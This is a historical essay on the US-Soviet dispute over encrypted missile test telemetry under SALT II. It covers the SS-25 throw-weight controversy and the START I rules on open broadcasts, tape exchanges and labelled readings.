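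Naming some channels would also have given the Soviets an excuse to encrypt all the others. In the SALT II talks they had suggested that they could encode everything not specifically related to verification, and a list of channels would have shown them what that covered. The Americans would then have lost much of the surplus information they had always collected, such as evidence of a missile's faults. In the accounts of the talks, no American official gives this as a reason for not naming channels, but the intelligence agencies had a strong incentive to consider it.

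Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence expert at the Hoover Institution, complained to Gertz in an interview that the designers of American collection systems had worried about technical sensitivity and never asked what the Soviets would do once they knew a system existed. The Soviets might use an intercepted channel to pass along what they wanted the Americans to believe. For example, a tester who knew that the Americans estimated thrust from one pressure reading could leave it unencrypted and adjust the instrument to give false readings. Relying on several unnamed channels lets a listener check one against another.

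American secrecy about telemetry predated the dispute. According to the Post, several administrations forbade their negotiators to mention the subject, even while trying to restrict "deliberate concealment measures". The two sides began to discuss telemetry only when a Soviet negotiator used the word.

The two American justifications are hard to reconcile, because if the Soviets already knew which channels mattered, as American officials claimed, a list of them would not have exposed American weaknesses. The best way to reconcile them is to distinguish the data American analysts wanted from the signals they could intercept. Any missile engineer knows that acceleration and thrust reveal throw-weight, so Soviet designers could work out what an analyst would want. But they could not be sure which signals reached American antennas, or how well the Americans could do without them.

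Given that distinction, the Americans could have asked for acceleration and engine pressure data from every stage of every missile, whether or not their stations could receive it. Such a list would have been based on the physics of throw-weight and disclosed little about American collection. The Federation of American Scientists urged something close to this, arguing that if the Soviets were already blocking the channels, naming them could do no further damage. The argument is strong but incomplete because, as Graybeal had warned, complaining about a channel shows that the Americans need it. However, the secret report had assumed that the Soviets knew the Americans lacked other sources of data on the new missiles, so the Americans had less to protect than their refusal implied.

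The refusal left the two governments with no way to test compliance, because the Commission had no list to check a flight against. The Soviets could maintain that they were withholding nothing the Americans needed, and the Americans could disagree. The same thing happened in a dispute about Soviet air defence missiles that might also work against ballistic missiles. The Soviet side said it could not give a substantive response because it did not know precisely what the American concern was based on.

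The Commission could still settle some disputes in these years. In June 1985 the two sides signed an understanding that restricted one way of operating air defence and missile defence equipment at the same time, and by September the CIA had seen no further instance of it. The two sides had managed to describe the conduct they were restricting, which they never did for encryption.

### Was it a violation?

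The best evidence for the American charge comes from what Soviet officials had accepted in 1979. SALT II does not define "impedes", but according to the Federation of American Scientists, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had accepted a note about it from Vance. The note stated that SALT II should ban encryption when it impeded verification, "as indeed it did on July 29 and December 21" of 1978. The Americans also reported a Soviet statement at the Vienna summit that there must be no encryption of "information involving parameters covered by the Treaty". Both go further than Gromyko's silence in Geneva. The treaty covers throw-weight, so if the Soviets hid the readings needed to estimate it, they broke the rule as they had described it.

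The intelligence evidence also supports the American charge. The secret report that Gertz quoted said there were no "alternative, normally available sources of data" for the SS-24, SS-25 and SS-N-20. According to the January 1984 directive, the Americans had data from only one SS-25 test to check the 50 percent rule on re-entry vehicle weight. Encryption is the obvious reason, although a failed flight or a badly placed ship could also leave a gap. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which thought most of Reagan's charges overblown, judged that the United States was "probably justified" in this one.

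Officials in both the Carter and the Reagan administrations conceded to the Post that it was a "judgment call" whether encryption was extensive enough to impede verification. An American staff report on SALT II acknowledged in 1979 that the two sides had no agreed criteria. Paul Warnke and Ralph Earle, who had led the American delegation, were comfortable with the ambiguity because they expected the Commission to resolve disputes. The Soviets insisted that they had stayed within the permitted range.

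The administration's other findings support a better argument for the Soviet side. In February 1985 it claimed "convincing evidence", from two years of tests, that the SS-25 was a banned new type. If the Americans could verify a violation, encryption had arguably not impeded verification. But encryption could impede verification without preventing it. In January 1984 the evidence had still been "somewhat ambiguous", and the Soviets disputed the American estimates of the missile's weight long afterwards. A year or more of doubt was a real obstacle to verification because the Soviets had started deploying the SS-25 by 1985.

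Specialists disagreed about how much telemetry mattered. The Federation of American Scientists called it a secondary and redundant source, since radar, satellites and ships also monitored the tests, and argued that even total encryption would not threaten American security. This contradicts the secret report less than it seems to, because the Federation was thinking mainly of the numbers of missiles and warheads and made an exception for throw-weight, the subject of the American complaint. Its argument about military importance is sound, but SALT II's rule on encryption did not depend on military importance.

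Critics of the two governments had no access to the recordings. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) claimed that most arms control experts challenged Reagan's conclusions on encryption, the SS-25 and Krasnoyarsk, but it is unclear how they could have ruled out the encryption charge without seeing the intercepted data. Some officials who might have seen the data were also uneasy. *Arms experts fault report* (1985), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quotes one American official who called the December report "a political document" that lacked a balanced picture. Another thought some of the purported violations might have military significance.

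The American refusal tends to hide a weakness in the Soviet position. If the encryption left enough data in the clear, the Soviets could have shown this by identifying the open channels and what they measured. They knew their own missiles, so this would have revealed something about the missiles but nothing about American listening posts. Apparently they chose not to do it. On the available evidence, Soviet encryption of telemetry from the new missiles probably did impede verification after 1982. The claim that the Soviets had broken a legal duty before 1981 is much weaker.

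### Reasons to encrypt besides cheating

Reagan's reports called the impeding of verification "deliberate", a claim about motive. To support it, the secret report stated that the Americans "must assume" the Soviets knew there were no other sources of data. The Americans' refusal to name channels made this assumption harder to establish. But the Soviets had continued encrypting after repeated complaints, so they at least knew that the Americans believed verification had suffered.

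The most ordinary explanation is that the Soviets wanted to hide how well their missiles performed. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that, as the United States tried to make its land-based missiles harder to destroy, the Soviets might want to hide the accuracy of the missiles that would target them. The United States had taken similar steps, encrypting telemetry from some shorter-range missiles and one single-warhead ICBM, and using capsules to recover data on how ICBM components performed during re-entry.

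Reports that the Soviets encrypted 90 percent or more of their telemetry suggest that they went well beyond the guidance and re-entry channels that show accuracy. But encrypting a whole broadcast may be simpler than choosing channels, especially when the tester does not know which ones the other side needs. A high percentage is therefore better evidence of indifference to American concerns than of intent to hide a banned missile.

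Earle's "subjective view" was that the Soviets had raised encryption when the United States made clear that it would not ratify SALT II and would only refrain from undercutting it. This fits the reported date of the increase, 1981. The Federation of American Scientists similarly suggested that in the following years Reagan's doubtful enthusiasm for arms control probably reduced the Soviet incentive to hold back. Raising encryption for these reasons would still have broken the Soviet commitment, but the Americans would have helped to weaken the rule they were accusing the Soviets of breaking.

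The Soviets reportedly encrypted telemetry from the SS-25, the SS-24 and the SS-N-20. Disguising the SS-25 as an old missile would not have required encrypting the other two. They had declared the SS-24 as their one permitted new type, and that limit applied only to ICBMs, while the SS-N-20 was launched from submarines. A general wish for secrecy must therefore explain part of the practice. But encryption was heaviest on the SS-25, as one would expect if they also had something particular to hide about its weight.

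### The decision to abandon SALT II's limits

The compliance reports became part of an argument over whether to keep observing SALT II. A year after the strategic arms talks had collapsed, Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that some hard-liners seemed to hope a tough report would prepare the way for dropping the treaty. Under the directive of February 1985, one aim of public and congressional briefings was to "develop support for appropriate responses". This shows that the administration meant to use its findings, but not that they were wrong.

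On 10 June 1985 Reagan decided to keep observing the SALT limits for the time being. He called on the Soviets to correct their violations, reverse their military build-up and negotiate seriously, and he asked the Defense Department to identify possible American responses. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the limits. He cited two Soviet programmes as violations of SALT II, the SS-25 and the encryption of telemetry. In his 1987 report to Congress he wrote that the continuing pattern of noncompliance was the primary reason for his 1986 decision.

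Encryption alone cannot explain why Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits in 1986, because the finding was essentially the same in 1984 and 1985, when he kept to them. By 1986 the Soviets had begun to deploy the SS-25, and Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, counted 72 of them on 1 June, "each one a violation". SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, and Reagan thought the Soviets had not followed up on their promises at the Geneva summit that November. Encryption supported his argument mainly as a reason to distrust the Soviets in future agreements.

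The American response also did nothing about encryption. In July 1986, at a special session of the Commission that the Soviets had requested, the Americans promised not to deploy more strategic launchers or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union, provided that the threat did not change significantly. They again proposed mutual restraint, and the Soviets declined. On 28 November the United States deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles, exceeding a SALT II limit.

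Reagan told Congress the following March that SALT II was now "behind us", and his report no longer examined Soviet conduct under the treaty in detail. He still maintained that encryption had impeded verification of key provisions and damaged the confidence needed for new treaties. But the United States had given up SALT II, which contained the only specific rule on telemetry encryption that it could accuse the Soviets of breaking.

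## The SS-25 and the dispute over its weight

The Soviet Union reportedly encrypted more telemetry on the SS-25 than on any other missile. It maintained that the SS-25 was a modernised version of the SS-13, a 1960s missile. The United States replied that the SS-25 was a second new type. SALT II allowed only one, and the Soviets had already declared the SS-24 as theirs. A modernised missile had to stay within SALT II's 5 percent tolerance, but by late 1985 the Americans estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight differed from the SS-13's by 50 percent.

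### Why the Soviets cited the SS-13

The exemption for one new type was a compromise. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans wanted it to cover the MX, a planned ten-warhead missile. The Soviets first wanted to limit it to single-warhead missiles, which would have covered their planned successor to the ageing SS-11 and stopped the MX. The final text let each side choose which kind of missile to exempt. Most Carter officials expected the Soviets to have to choose between a single-warhead missile and one like the MX.

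The Soviets instead built both. They first flew the ten-warhead SS-24 in October 1982 and declared it their new type. On 8 February 1983 they launched the single-warhead SS-25 from Plesetsk, a test centre in northern Russia. They gave no formal explanation, but when the Americans asked, they described it as a modernised SS-13.

The Soviets had few other missiles to cite as the original that the SS-25 modernized. The SS-25 had three solid-fuel stages, and SALT II required the original to have the same. *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, a State Department memorandum (Timbie 1985), lists the SS-13, SS-16 and SS-20 as earlier Soviet solid-fuel missiles of similar size. SALT II banned the SS-16 by name, and the SS-20 did not have the range of an ICBM. That left the SS-13, which also had three solid-fuel stages.

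The Federation suspected that the Soviets had planned to use the SS-13 as the baseline for a new missile while they were negotiating SALT II. After the two sides had agreed on the 5 percent tolerance, the Soviet delegation suddenly proposed that it should restrict only increases in size, which would have allowed any number of new smaller missiles. The Americans did not accept the change, but they did not list which old missiles the Soviets could modernise. Planning to use the SS-13 would not have been cheating, since a new missile within 5 percent of it was legal, but the Americans knew unusually little about the missile the Soviets had chosen.

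### The American figures

The public argument was about ratios, because neither government published either missile's weight in kilograms. The newspaper columnists Evans and Novak reported the first figure in *The Cheating on the PL5* (1983), whose title uses an early American name for the SS-25. They wrote that the missile's third test, on 30 May 1983, was the first that the Americans could examine with a radar ship in the Bering Sea. Two laboratories broadly agreed that the SS-25's throw-weight was slightly more than 200 percent of the SS-13's, or about double. Later in the article the columnists called this a 200 percent increase, which would have meant triple.

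The CIA sent the data back to the laboratories for further study and ordered a major effort to break the encryption. Evans and Novak thought the agency wanted to avoid forcing Reagan into a confrontation. That may have been part of the reason, but caution was also sensible because the weight was estimated mainly from radar observations of one flight.

The American estimate changed. *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered* (Gertz, 1986) described a secret report of December 1985, based on more than 20 test flights, that called the SS-25 "a completely different missile" and put the excess over the SS-13 at 50 percent. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency used the same figure publicly in 1986, according to the Washington Post. If the leaked figure of 1983 was accurate, the Americans had since either cut their estimate for the SS-25 by a quarter or raised the one for the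 SS-13 by a third. Either correction was far larger than the 5 percent they were trying to check.

But with a difference of 50 percent, the American estimates could have been far off and the SS-25 would still have exceeded the limit. Suppose the American estimate for the SS-13 is 100 units. A modernised version could then be between 95 and 105 units, while the American estimate for the SS-25 is 150. The table shows how wrong the Americans would have had to be for the SS-25 to comply.

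| Assumption | SS-13 | SS-25 | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar estimate reported in 1983 | 100 | just over 200 | just over 100% | New type |
| American estimate of 1985 | 100 | 150 | 50% | New type |
| SS-13 is 10% heavier than estimated, and SS-25 estimate is 10% too high | 110 | 136 | 24% | New type |
| SS-13 is 20% heavier than estimated, and SS-25 estimate is 20% too high | 120 | 125 | 4% | Modernisation |
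| Only the SS-13 estimate is wrong | 143 | 150 | 5% | Modernisation, just |
| Only the SS-25 estimate is wrong | 100 | 105 | 5% | Modernisation, just |

Humphrey had cited an uncertainty of 10 percent for missile volume. Errors of that size in the two throw-weights would not have cleared the SS-25, even if both favoured the Soviet case, but errors of 20 percent would have.

According to the Washington Post, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, claimed in June 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the throw-weight of the SS-13 and overestimated that of the SS-25. He cited technicalities that Washington rejected. The newspaper gave no Soviet numbers. His claim is possible, but it would require either two large errors in opposite directions or one very large error.

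### A baseline from the 1960s

The American estimate was easier to challenge on the SS-13 than on the SS-25. The Soviets first tested the SS-13 in 1965 and deployed it from 1967 to 1969. It had problems with its guidance and solid-fuel motor, and they deployed only 60. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the United States never obtained complete data on its launch-weight or throw-weight. No treaty in the 1960s depended on those numbers, and a small force of unsuccessful missiles was probably not a top priority for American analysts.

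Data from SS-25 tests could not improve the Americans' data on the SS-13. Even if they had been able to measure the SS-25 to the kilogram, they would still have been comparing it with an SS-13 estimate based on incomplete recordings.

The Soviets knew the SS-13's weight and told the Americans that their calculation of it was wrong. They could have supported this by handing over recordings of old tests, with the calibrations needed to read them, or by firing an SS-13 from their existing force with unencrypted telemetry. Either step would have revealed the performance of an obsolete missile, a minor sacrifice to answer a charge of cheating. The American accounts do not mention any such offer. Its apparent absence weakens the Soviet claim but does not disprove it, because the Soviets treated even routine military data as secret.

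### What counted as throw-weight

Unlike the SS-13, the SS-25 had a device for aiming its re-entry vehicle after the last stage had burnt out. The device counted towards throw-weight, so the SS-13's throw-weight was mostly its re-entry vehicle, while the SS-25's was its re-entry vehicle plus the device.

In 1984, American intelligence reportedly estimated that the re-entry vehicle made up 40 to 50 percent of the SS-25's throw-weight. If the throw-weight was 150 units, as later estimated, the re-entry vehicle weighed 60 to 75 units, less than the SS-13's at roughly 100 units. By this reckoning, the aiming device accounted for all of the SS-25's extra throw-weight over the SS-13.

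The Soviets reportedly also wanted the SS-13's throw-weight to include instruments carried on the old missile, which may have been one of the technicalities Akhromeyev had in mind. Their argument made some engineering sense because every ICBM has to carry guidance equipment somewhere. If the SS-25 carried its guidance on the aiming device and the SS-13 carried its guidance on the last stage, the treaty would count only the SS-25's, and the comparison would exaggerate how much the payload had grown.

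The treaty's wording favours the Americans, however. The definition of throw-weight in *SALT II Text* does not mention instruments. A common understanding adds that a device for aiming a single re-entry vehicle counts only if it cannot add more than 1,000 metres per second to the vehicle's speed. An ICBM's last stage adds much more than that, so the stage and the equipment fixed to it fall outside the definition. For the instruments alone to support the Soviet case, they would also have had to weigh 43 units, nearly half as much as everything the Americans had counted.

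### The re-entry vehicle's share

In December 1985 the White House also argued that the SS-25 would violate SALT II even if it was an existing type, as the Soviets claimed. The treaty's 50 percent rule on the re-entry vehicle's share of the throw-weight would then apply, and the White House said the missile would break it. The Soviets therefore had to answer both charges.

The Soviets told the Americans that the SS-25's real re-entry vehicle weighed more than 50 percent of the missile's throw-weight. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets also implied that they had replaced it with a lighter instrument package in tests. By March 1984 the Americans had only four or five flights to study, so they could not check this.

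The Soviet explanation would have weakened Moscow's answer to the main charge, because a lighter test package implied a heavier deployed missile. If the American estimate of 150 units (with the SS-13 at 100) was right and the package released in the tests made up 40 percent of that, or 60 units, the rest of the payload weighed 90. A real re-entry vehicle that met the 50 percent rule would have to weigh at least 90 as well, so the deployed missile's throw-weight would be at least 180 units, 80 percent above the SS-13's instead of 50 percent. If the package made up 45 percent, the total would be at least 165.

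The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Akhromeyev's claim that the Americans had overestimated the SS-25. Observers who measured a missile flying with a lightened payload would tend to underestimate it, unless they had corrected for the substitution. The Soviets could make both replies consistent only by claiming that the SS-13 was much heavier than the Americans believed.

The instrument package also raised a legal problem, because SALT II forbade each side to "flight-test or deploy" an existing missile that broke the 50 percent rule. If the package counted as a re-entry vehicle, each flight with it was a violation, whatever the Soviets later put on the deployed missile. To defend the flights, they would have had to argue that it was not a re-entry vehicle.

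Some American officials expected the Soviets to try another defence. SALT II had a looser rule for single-warhead missiles without an aiming device, whose re-entry vehicle only had to weigh as much as the lightest one on any of that side's existing multiple-warhead missiles. The SS-13 fell under this rule, so the Soviets might have claimed that its modernised version did too. The Federation thought the SS-25 would clearly have met this weight requirement, but called the argument debatable. The rule's plain wording covers missiles without an aiming device, and the SS-25 had one. The Soviets did not use the argument.

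The Federation saw little danger that the Soviets could quickly add warheads to the SS-25, because a missile whose re-entry vehicle took up 40 to 50 percent of the throw-weight probably could not carry even one more. A second vehicle of the same weight would raise the payload by 40 percent or more and shorten the range considerably, unless the designers lightened the rest of the payload. The Reagan administration was more concerned. The White House's classified *National Security Decision Directive 260* of February 1987 predicted that the Soviets would test a new version of the SS-25 within three years, and that it might carry several warheads.

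### Outside analysts and the START figures

In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists concluded that the United States did not know enough about the SS-25 or the SS-13 to prove a violation. It expected a missile of 1983 to differ significantly from one designed in the mid-1960s, and it acknowledged that the Soviets had broken the spirit of the limit. But it would not treat the SS-25 as a violation without conclusive evidence of a difference above 5 percent. Because the Soviets had linked the SS-25 to the SS-13, the Federation also dismissed a theory that it might pass as a variant of the SS-24, whose dimensions the treaty would not fix until its 25th launch.

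Miller (1985), who taught defence studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a similar view a year later in *SALT Shakers*. He wrote of the SS-25, "The treaty is clear; the evidence is not." He contrasted it with a 1970s dispute over silos that the Soviets seemed to be building in breach of SALT I. Moscow had settled that dispute by supplying information that the silos did not hold missiles. Miller thought the Soviets would not do the same under SALT II because the United States had refused to ratify it.

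Both assessments were reasonable at the time, but neither analyst had the 50 percent figure, which appeared in the press in 1986. With a margin that wide, the uncertainty both had stressed matters less. The Soviets continued to deny any violation. After Weinberger announced in October 1985 that they were deploying the missile, foreign ministry spokesman Vladimir Lomeiko said that no deployment "could be considered a breach of SALT II", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*.

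START I produced better evidence. The two governments exchanged data current as of 1 September 1990, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, an official American guide to the exchange, explains that the data attributed a throw-weight to each deployed type of missile. The values usually quoted are 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25, which is 67 percent more. SALT II's tolerance would have limited a version of the SS-13 to 630 kilograms.

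These figures strongly favour the American side but do not settle the matter completely. START had its own rules for calculating throw-weight, which could give a different result from SALT II's definition. To close the gap, however, the SS-13 would have needed about 350 kilograms more countable equipment, which is over half its quoted throw-weight. If the quoted values are right, the SS-25 was very probably a second new type. An American presidential report still listed it as a violation in 1993.

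The dispute also affected the START negotiations. Rowny recalled in his interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that throw-weight was still an obstacle in the last months of the talks in 1991, because the Soviets refused to make it one of the criteria for a new type. The final treaty barred a state from increasing an existing missile's throw-weight by more than 21 percent of its declared value, about four times the increase SALT II allowed.

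### What open telemetry could have settled

Encryption most hindered efforts to determine the re-entry vehicle's share of the throw-weight. At steady thrust, acceleration would have jumped by 67 percent at release if the share was 40 percent, and by 100 percent if it was 50 percent. Even a noisy recording could probably have distinguished the two. One readable acceleration channel from a flight where the engine fired both before and after the release might have been enough.

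Unencrypted telemetry from the re-entry vehicle might also have shown whether it was carrying instruments instead of a warhead, but would not have settled whether such a package counted as a re-entry vehicle.

Encryption helped delay an American finding on the SS-25's throw-weight. Officials who privately accused the Soviets in early 1983 told the public in March that they lacked hard evidence, and the White House did not report a definite violation until February 1985. American ships also contributed to the delay by missing at least one early test. Further flights and other sensors eventually gave the administration an estimate it trusted, although no outsider could examine it. Open telemetry would have let the Americans reach that estimate sooner and would have made Akhromeyev's claim that they had overestimated the missile much harder to sustain.

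Even if the Soviets had broadcast the telemetry from every SS-25 flight unencrypted, they could still have disputed the SS-13's weight and the treatment of its instruments. The Americans could have reduced the risk of such a dispute in 1979 by insisting on a declared throw-weight for each existing missile.

In June 1985 Reagan declared that the Soviets could not correct the violation, and Miller noted that Reagan reserved the right to build a second new American missile in response. The United States was already developing one, the small single-warhead Midgetman. The Federation pointed out that the Scowcroft Commission, a panel that had advised Reagan on strategic forces, favoured both countries moving towards such missiles, because a mobile missile with one warhead is harder to destroy and less threatening than a large missile in a silo. Many American experts would have preferred the Soviets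 to build the SS-25 rather than the SS-24, which was permitted.

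## START I: open broadcasts, exchanged tapes and narrow exceptions

Under SALT II, a government that objected to encryption had to show that it impeded verification, which was hard to do without disclosing what its own stations picked up. START I required each side to broadcast, without encryption, every measurement made on board a test missile and to give the other side a recording afterwards. A government that received an encrypted signal no longer had to argue that it needed the data and only had to check whether the flight came under one of the treaty's few exceptions.

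### From a conditional ban to a general one

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, agreed on the principle at their Washington summit in December 1987, promising in a joint statement that the new treaty would ban telemetry encryption and allow full access to all telemetry broadcast in flight. When the Americans asked for an end to all encryption in 1985, the Soviets had still wanted to know which channels the Americans needed.

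The statement gave no reason for Moscow's concession. The most likely reason is the INF Treaty, which the two leaders signed at the same summit. The Soviet Union had just accepted permanent American monitors at a missile plant, and unencrypted radio signals were a small concession by comparison. The ban also applied to American testers, who had encrypted some of their own telemetry, so Soviet listeners stood to gain.

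A general ban also avoided the problem Rowny had called a "Catch 22". In 1978, before the two sides had settled what the treaty would limit, the Soviets had promised not to hide evidence relevant to it. The START negotiators worked on verification in parallel with the limits, according to a fact sheet published by FAS. More importantly, a duty to broadcast all telemetry did not depend on the limits.

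By October 1990 the draft treaty had a set of "data denial" provisions, but the two sides still disagreed on how strong the broadcasts had to be and whether to exchange recordings of them. In his interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Rowny recalled that the Soviets were still refusing to exchange telemetry data in 1991, which he counted among the major obstacles to the treaty. Shortly before the London economic summit in July, President Bush wrote to Gorbachev with the American "bottom line" on each open issue, to the dismay of his own negotiators in Geneva. By the time Bush left for London, only the definition of a new type of missile remained unresolved. The Soviets had therefore accepted the exchange, though Rowny does not explain what they received in return.

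### One watt or "current practices"

A country testing a missile could obey a ban on encryption but transmit at such low power that only its own stations near the flight path could pick up the signal. In 1990 the negotiators considered requiring a transmission power of at least one watt to prevent this, but the agency that ran American spy satellites objected.

In a memo dated 18 October 1990 (*DNRO-DCI Memo Re*), Martin Faga, director of the National Reconnaissance Office, warned the head of the CIA about agreeing to the one-watt limit. He wanted both sides to continue broadcasting according to "current practices", which would keep power at a level the Americans could already collect and would also cover other features of the signal. He also wanted them to exchange recordings regularly, to guard against later changes in the conditions for collection. Douglas MacEachin, who headed the CIA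 director's arms control staff, had been arguing for both measures within the government. Faga asked that the issue go to the foreign ministers in November.

Faga's concern was partly about money. Suppose a Soviet missile transmitted at ten watts (an invented figure). A one-watt minimum would let the Soviets cut the signal to a tenth of its strength, and a satellite would then need an antenna about three times as wide to collect the same power. A satellite that stays above one point on the equator orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, where the signal is roughly 1,300 times weaker than at 1,000 kilometres. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was already worried about monitoring START and had insisted on keeping, until the matter was resolved, a programme that Faga's office wanted to end.

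If the Americans had requested a specific minimum power, a Soviet engineer who knew an American satellite's orbit could have used the figure to estimate roughly how sensitive its receiver was. A stated minimum also invites the tester to reduce power to that level, and Graybeal had made the same objection to precise limits on concealment. With "current practices", the Americans avoided both problems by asking the Soviets to continue something they already knew how to do. American officials had taken the same approach in 1985, when they asked for a return to the practices of June 1979.

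But the phrase gave no standard for a new missile, which has no current practice, and the two governments might have described an old missile's practice differently. The Americans were also dissatisfied with the signals they were getting. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990), written six weeks later, conceded that Soviet practice allowed collection that was "adequate but not robust", both within a single test and from one launch to the next.

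That second memo was a reply to the White House's National Security Council staff, who wanted a fallback position before Soviet experts arrived in December and had asked which parameters the intelligence agencies would specify if they had to. The office proposed four, with values chosen to keep the share of wrongly received digits acceptably low on a high percentage of tests. Censors removed the parameters and most of the office's worries about negotiating them. American intelligence was also divided. According to the memo's cover sheet, Admiral William Studemann, the director of NSA, had argued for negotiating detailed technical parameters from the start. His case was reasonable, since the Americans could have hidden what their collectors could do by asking for more power than they needed.

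The National Reconnaissance Office still preferred a promise to maintain practices "sufficient" for the other side to monitor the treaty, with "sufficient" defined by current power and modulation (the way a radio signal carries information). It wanted the two sides to hold technical talks whenever conditions changed. This rule would have been looser than it looks, because once practices had changed, the two governments would again have argued about how much the monitoring side needed, as they had under SALT II.

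Article X of the treaty, as printed in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *START Treaty* (1994), sets no minimum broadcast power and does not mention current practices. It leaves the methods of "processing and transmitting" telemetry to the testing side. The American agencies did get an exchange of recordings. Because the testing side had to hand over a recording, the other side needed to intercept only enough of the broadcast to check that the recording was genuine, so a weak signal mattered less.

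### What a tester had to broadcast

Article X begins by requiring the testing side to make on-board measurements during every flight test of an ICBM or submarine-launched missile and to broadcast all the resulting telemetry. The testing side could choose what to measure. According to the official American commentary on the treaty, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the measurement requirement stopped a state from withholding a recording on the grounds that its missile had broadcast nothing.

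START left testers free to choose what to measure, so a tester could keep information from the other side by leaving out an instrument. Its own engineers would then have to do without the readings too, whereas SALT II had allowed a tester to collect a measurement and deny it to the other side.

The second paragraph bans any activity that "denies full access" to telemetry and lists four examples. They closely match the practices that had worried Americans in the early 1980s:

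- **Encryption**, which the treaty defines as a reversible transformation that gives the data a random character.
- **Jamming**, or creating interference on the broadcast frequencies.
- **Narrow directional beaming**, which confines the signal to a few places. On 29 July 1991, at the last plenary meeting, the two delegations stated that the purpose of this ban was to ensure that missiles broadcast in nearly all directions.
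- **Encapsulation**, including the use of ejectable capsules or recoverable re-entry vehicles.

The definition of encryption made a breach relatively easy to recognise. An ordinary telemetry signal contains a fixed pattern that recurs many times a second to mark where each block of readings starts. A listener can find this pattern without understanding the readings, and encrypting the whole stream removes it. An American analyst could therefore tell that a channel was encrypted without knowing what it measured or whether he needed the data.

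The general ban in the same paragraph is less precise. Taken literally, it applies to anything that "denies full access", whatever the tester intended, so an unusually weak signal might break the rule. The American commentary instead describes a ban on practices "intended to deny" access, which would require proof of intent. SALT II had left the same doubt about whether a violation required intent, but the doubt mattered less under START because the four listed practices covered the most obvious methods of denying access.

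Article X also barred testers from using a re-entry vehicle to broadcast data about the missile's stages or dispensing mechanism. The treaty allowed more secrecy for re-entry vehicle telemetry than for other telemetry, so without this rule a tester could have concealed booster data by sending it through the vehicle's transmitter.

START also helped each side know when to listen for the other's telemetry. A separate 1988 agreement required each side to announce a launch at least 24 hours ahead and give the date, launch area and expected impact area, according to the U.S. Army's *Historic Background* in a review of START's effects on Army programmes. The lack of such warning had been one objection to replacing the Iranian stations with U-2 aircraft.

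### Tapes, deadlines and playback machines

The Telemetry Protocol, an integral part of the treaty, governed the exchange of recordings. As signed in 1991, it gave the testing side 50 days after a flight to hand over tapes with all the telemetry the missile had broadcast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, another official American commentary, notes that copies were acceptable. If several ground stations had recorded the same signal, the tester could merge their recordings into one, as long as it left nothing out.

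Each tape came with a summary that gave the missile type, the date, the recording speed and the broadcast frequency of each track. The summary also had to list every period for which the tester had no recording or a poor one, and explain the gap where possible. This let the receiving side ask about an unlisted gap without admitting that its own stations had heard the missing passage.

A government that found a tape incomplete or too poor to process had 45 days to object. It did not have to explain why it wanted the missing data or connect them to a treaty limit. The testing side then had 30 days to supply a better copy or explain why it could not. The process could take no more than 125 days from flight to answer. If the receiving side was not satisfied with the explanation, it could take the matter to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's body for handling disputes and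 adjusting procedures.

The two countries recorded telemetry in different ways, so either could have handed over the required tapes without the other being able to play them. To prevent this, each side had to demonstrate its tapes and playback equipment within 120 days of signing the treaty and let the other acquire the equipment. If a side later changed its equipment, it had to give a new demonstration at least 30 days before the first flight that used the changed equipment.

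The U.S. Department of State's *Provision and Installation of Equipment Necessary for and Equipment Related to Playback* lists the equipment exchanged. Russia supplied tape recorders, a demodulator to recover the data from the recorded signal, and the recording units for two of its telemetry systems. The United States supplied an analogue tape machine, a time-code reader and a Panasonic video cassette recorder from a demonstration in Washington in August 1992. As a goodwill gesture, it added a telemetry receiver and other processing equipment that the treaty did not require. Each side paid to deliver its equipment to the other's capital and install it, with a team of up to 17 people. The receiving side paid for later training, maintenance and spare parts. The documentation could stay in the supplier's language.

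### Which readings came with labels

Telemetry arrives as a long string of digits, and a listener has to work out where each reading starts and what it measures. The protocol let listeners locate nearly all the readings but identified what was measured for only a few.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile sends "words" of eight binary digits, 100 words to a "frame" and 50 frames a second, or 40,000 digits a second. Dividing up the digits requires the word length, the frame length, the frame rate and the pattern that marks the start of a frame. The testing side had to supply all of this, along with the position of every data element in the frame and how the digits represented its value. It also had to disclose any method used to compress the data or correct errors.

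If an instrument's value takes up two words, the receiver has to know which comes first to read it correctly. The pair 3 and 200 stands for 968 if the first word is the more significant one, and for 51,203 if the second is. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annex to the U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XVI* (1997), the American delegation told the commission that it would give the position and representation of every data element that occupied more than one word. The statement is headed as "coordinated" language, so the delegations had probably discussed the matter and settled it without a formal amendment.

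But knowing where a reading is does not tell the receiver what it measures. The protocol required only a designator for each data element, which could be an arbitrary code. The testing side had to give the names and the conversion factors, which turn digits into physical values, only for readings needed to determine three things:

- the acceleration of the stages and the dispensing mechanism;
- the times at which the stages and the dispensing mechanism separated;
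- the times of the commands to separate re-entry vehicles, and of their release.

These readings bear most directly on throw-weight and the number of re-entry vehicles. An analyst with the tape could therefore check the limits without first guessing which line came from the accelerometer. The tape also contained chamber pressure, pump speed and steering corrections, but without labels. Analysts could still try to identify these by the old methods, and knowing the acceleration would have made this easier, since a thrust reading has to rise and fall with it.

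START thus included the list of important measurements that the Soviets had asked for in the 1980s. The Americans could now accept such a list because the side testing a missile had to broadcast even unlisted measurements, and the receiving side lost only the labels for these. The list also revealed little about American listening posts because it was the same for both sides.

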